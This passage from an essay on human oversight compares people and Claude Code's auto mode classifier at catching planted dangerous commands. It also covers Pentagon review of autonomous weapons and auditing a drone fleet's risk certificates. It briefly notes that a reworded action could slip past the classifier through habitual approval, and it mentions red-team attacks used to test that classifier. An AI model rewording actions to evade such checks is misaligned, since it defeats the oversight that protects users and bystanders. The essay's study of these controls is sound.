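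A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer of the fleet's certificates would approve 99.9 percent of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, which is better evidence of whether they pay attention. But they may have rejected plans they disliked rather than plans that were dangerous. Many users also avoid approval requests altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission checks, as happened in about a quarter of interactive sessions.

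To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automatic check that uses a separate classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

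Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers rejected only six of them. Adding human review to the automatic check would therefore have stopped 943 commands in total, or 89.6 percent. If the testers had caught the missed commands at the same rate as the others, they would have rejected about 16. Some of the commands that auto mode missed were probably hard for people to spot too.

Anthropic produced this evidence for its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users do. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, so readers can't compare the drawbacks of the two kinds of review.

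Data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The repeated blocks may put the user on guard, but a user who approves out of habit could let through a reworded version of something the classifier had stopped.

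### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Senior reviewers can spend months on one decision. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces use it. This approval process resembles the design layer of Mary Cummings's "meaningful human certification".

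At the first review, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also be designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or request operator input. Before the weapon is used, they must verify that it was tested under realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. Under the directive, the risk of unintended attacks should be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but there is no numerical limit on harm.

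Several exemptions matter for bystanders. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. Weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify, although Patriots in a similar role killed three airmen. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

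In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) listed this January 2023 edition as the latest. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) worried about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset those risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

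It is hard to tell whether the review has protected anyone. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of failed attempts to learn how the Pentagon was applying it. Breaking Defense inferred from one Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress now requires notice of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on approvals and deployments.

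Approval before use also depends on people monitoring the system afterward. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials working on 10 military AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, drawn from more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

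Human review may soon rely more on monitoring. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. A person who monitors a system must notice a mistake and intervene in time, whereas a system that needs approval does not act until a person agrees.

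### Making review informative

A reviewer is most useful when they have evidence that did not pass through the system. For the yard, that could be the original camera images and a phone call to the customer. Before the Belgrade bombing, reviewers checked the target's coordinates against a database entry that contained the same error, so the check could not reveal it.

Reviewers who see the figure of 0.00008 first may look for reasons to agree with it. An operator can instead show them the images, have them record whether the yard looks clear, and only then reveal the figure. If a reviewer's judgment conflicts with the figure, the case can go to a second reviewer. This takes longer, which is another reason to send people fewer certificates.

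Reviewers also need permission to refuse certificates. If a supervisor complains about every late parcel, reviewers will soon refuse very few. The operator can check for this by recording how often supervisors overturn refusals, and whether refusals become rarer when the fleet is behind schedule.

The operator can measure how many wrong certificates reviewers catch by planting some. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted certificates, the Clopper-Pearson method gives 95 percent confidence that their true detection rate is at least 51 percent. A planted certificate must never lead to a real action. In the Claude Code study, approving the dangerous text did not run anything dangerous. Planting also makes faults more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. But the measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

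The same method can test an automatic check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

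Auditing a sample of certificates is a good way to find patterns of error, but it is likely to miss any particular error. If auditors examine a random 500 of the fleet's 10,000 certificates each day, they have a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 10 wrong ones. Over 30 days, they would see about 15 wrong certificates. That may be enough to show that most of the errors come from yards with sheds, and engineers can then fix the fault for every later landing. Wang's certificates would help because they record what the system assumed when it decided and, later, what happened.

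The operator should also compare the certified probabilities with outcomes. The fleet carries out up to 3.65 million actions a year. If every certificate correctly states a risk of at most 0.0001, those actions should cause no more than 365 injuries on average. If injuries were independent, the total would typically vary by about 19 by chance, so 450 injuries would be strong evidence that many certificates were wrong. A total below 365 would not prove that each certificate was right, since very safe landings could offset a group of dangerous ones.

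With a threshold of one in a million, the same fleet should cause at most about four injuries a year, too few for auditors to tell reliably from one year's total whether the true risk is twice the limit. They would learn more by counting errors that happen more often, such as "clear" readings from yards where somebody was present. Because refused actions have no outcomes to check, the operator needs dummies or simulations to find out how many refusals were mistaken.

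### When a person should decide

The best argument for human review is that people can use facts that the designers left out. A customer might mention that a children's party is about to start, which the drone may have no way to take into account. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. He was right, and no rule in the system would have led to that conclusion. His case shows that a reviewer can recognise when a report makes no sense, although we can't infer from one famous success how often people overrule correct warnings.

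Supporters also want someone to be answerable for the decision. Devitt (2022) argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, had the power to intervene and were free to decide. A reviewer with two minutes and a one-line summary does not meet the first condition, and a Patriot operator with one minute may have had little power to intervene. Devitt warns that operators can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for an accident while the people who built and deployed the system escape it. Adding a reviewer with so little time and information gives the public someone to punish but does not make bystanders safer.

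Often a system must act too quickly for a person to approve every action. A car, for example, cannot wait two minutes for permission to brake. When there is time, the volume of requests fatigues reviewers, as it has Claude Code's users.

These objections are strongest when people review thousands of routine approvals, and the argument from context when they review a few unusual cases. Some users already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks Claude Code's reviews of other teams' work himself. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

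Human review of unusual cases protects bystanders only if those cases reach the reviewer. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show why the agent alone cannot decide when to call a person. A separate program could require a person's approval for any action that would reach a computer outside an agreed list, regardless of where the agent believes it is operating.
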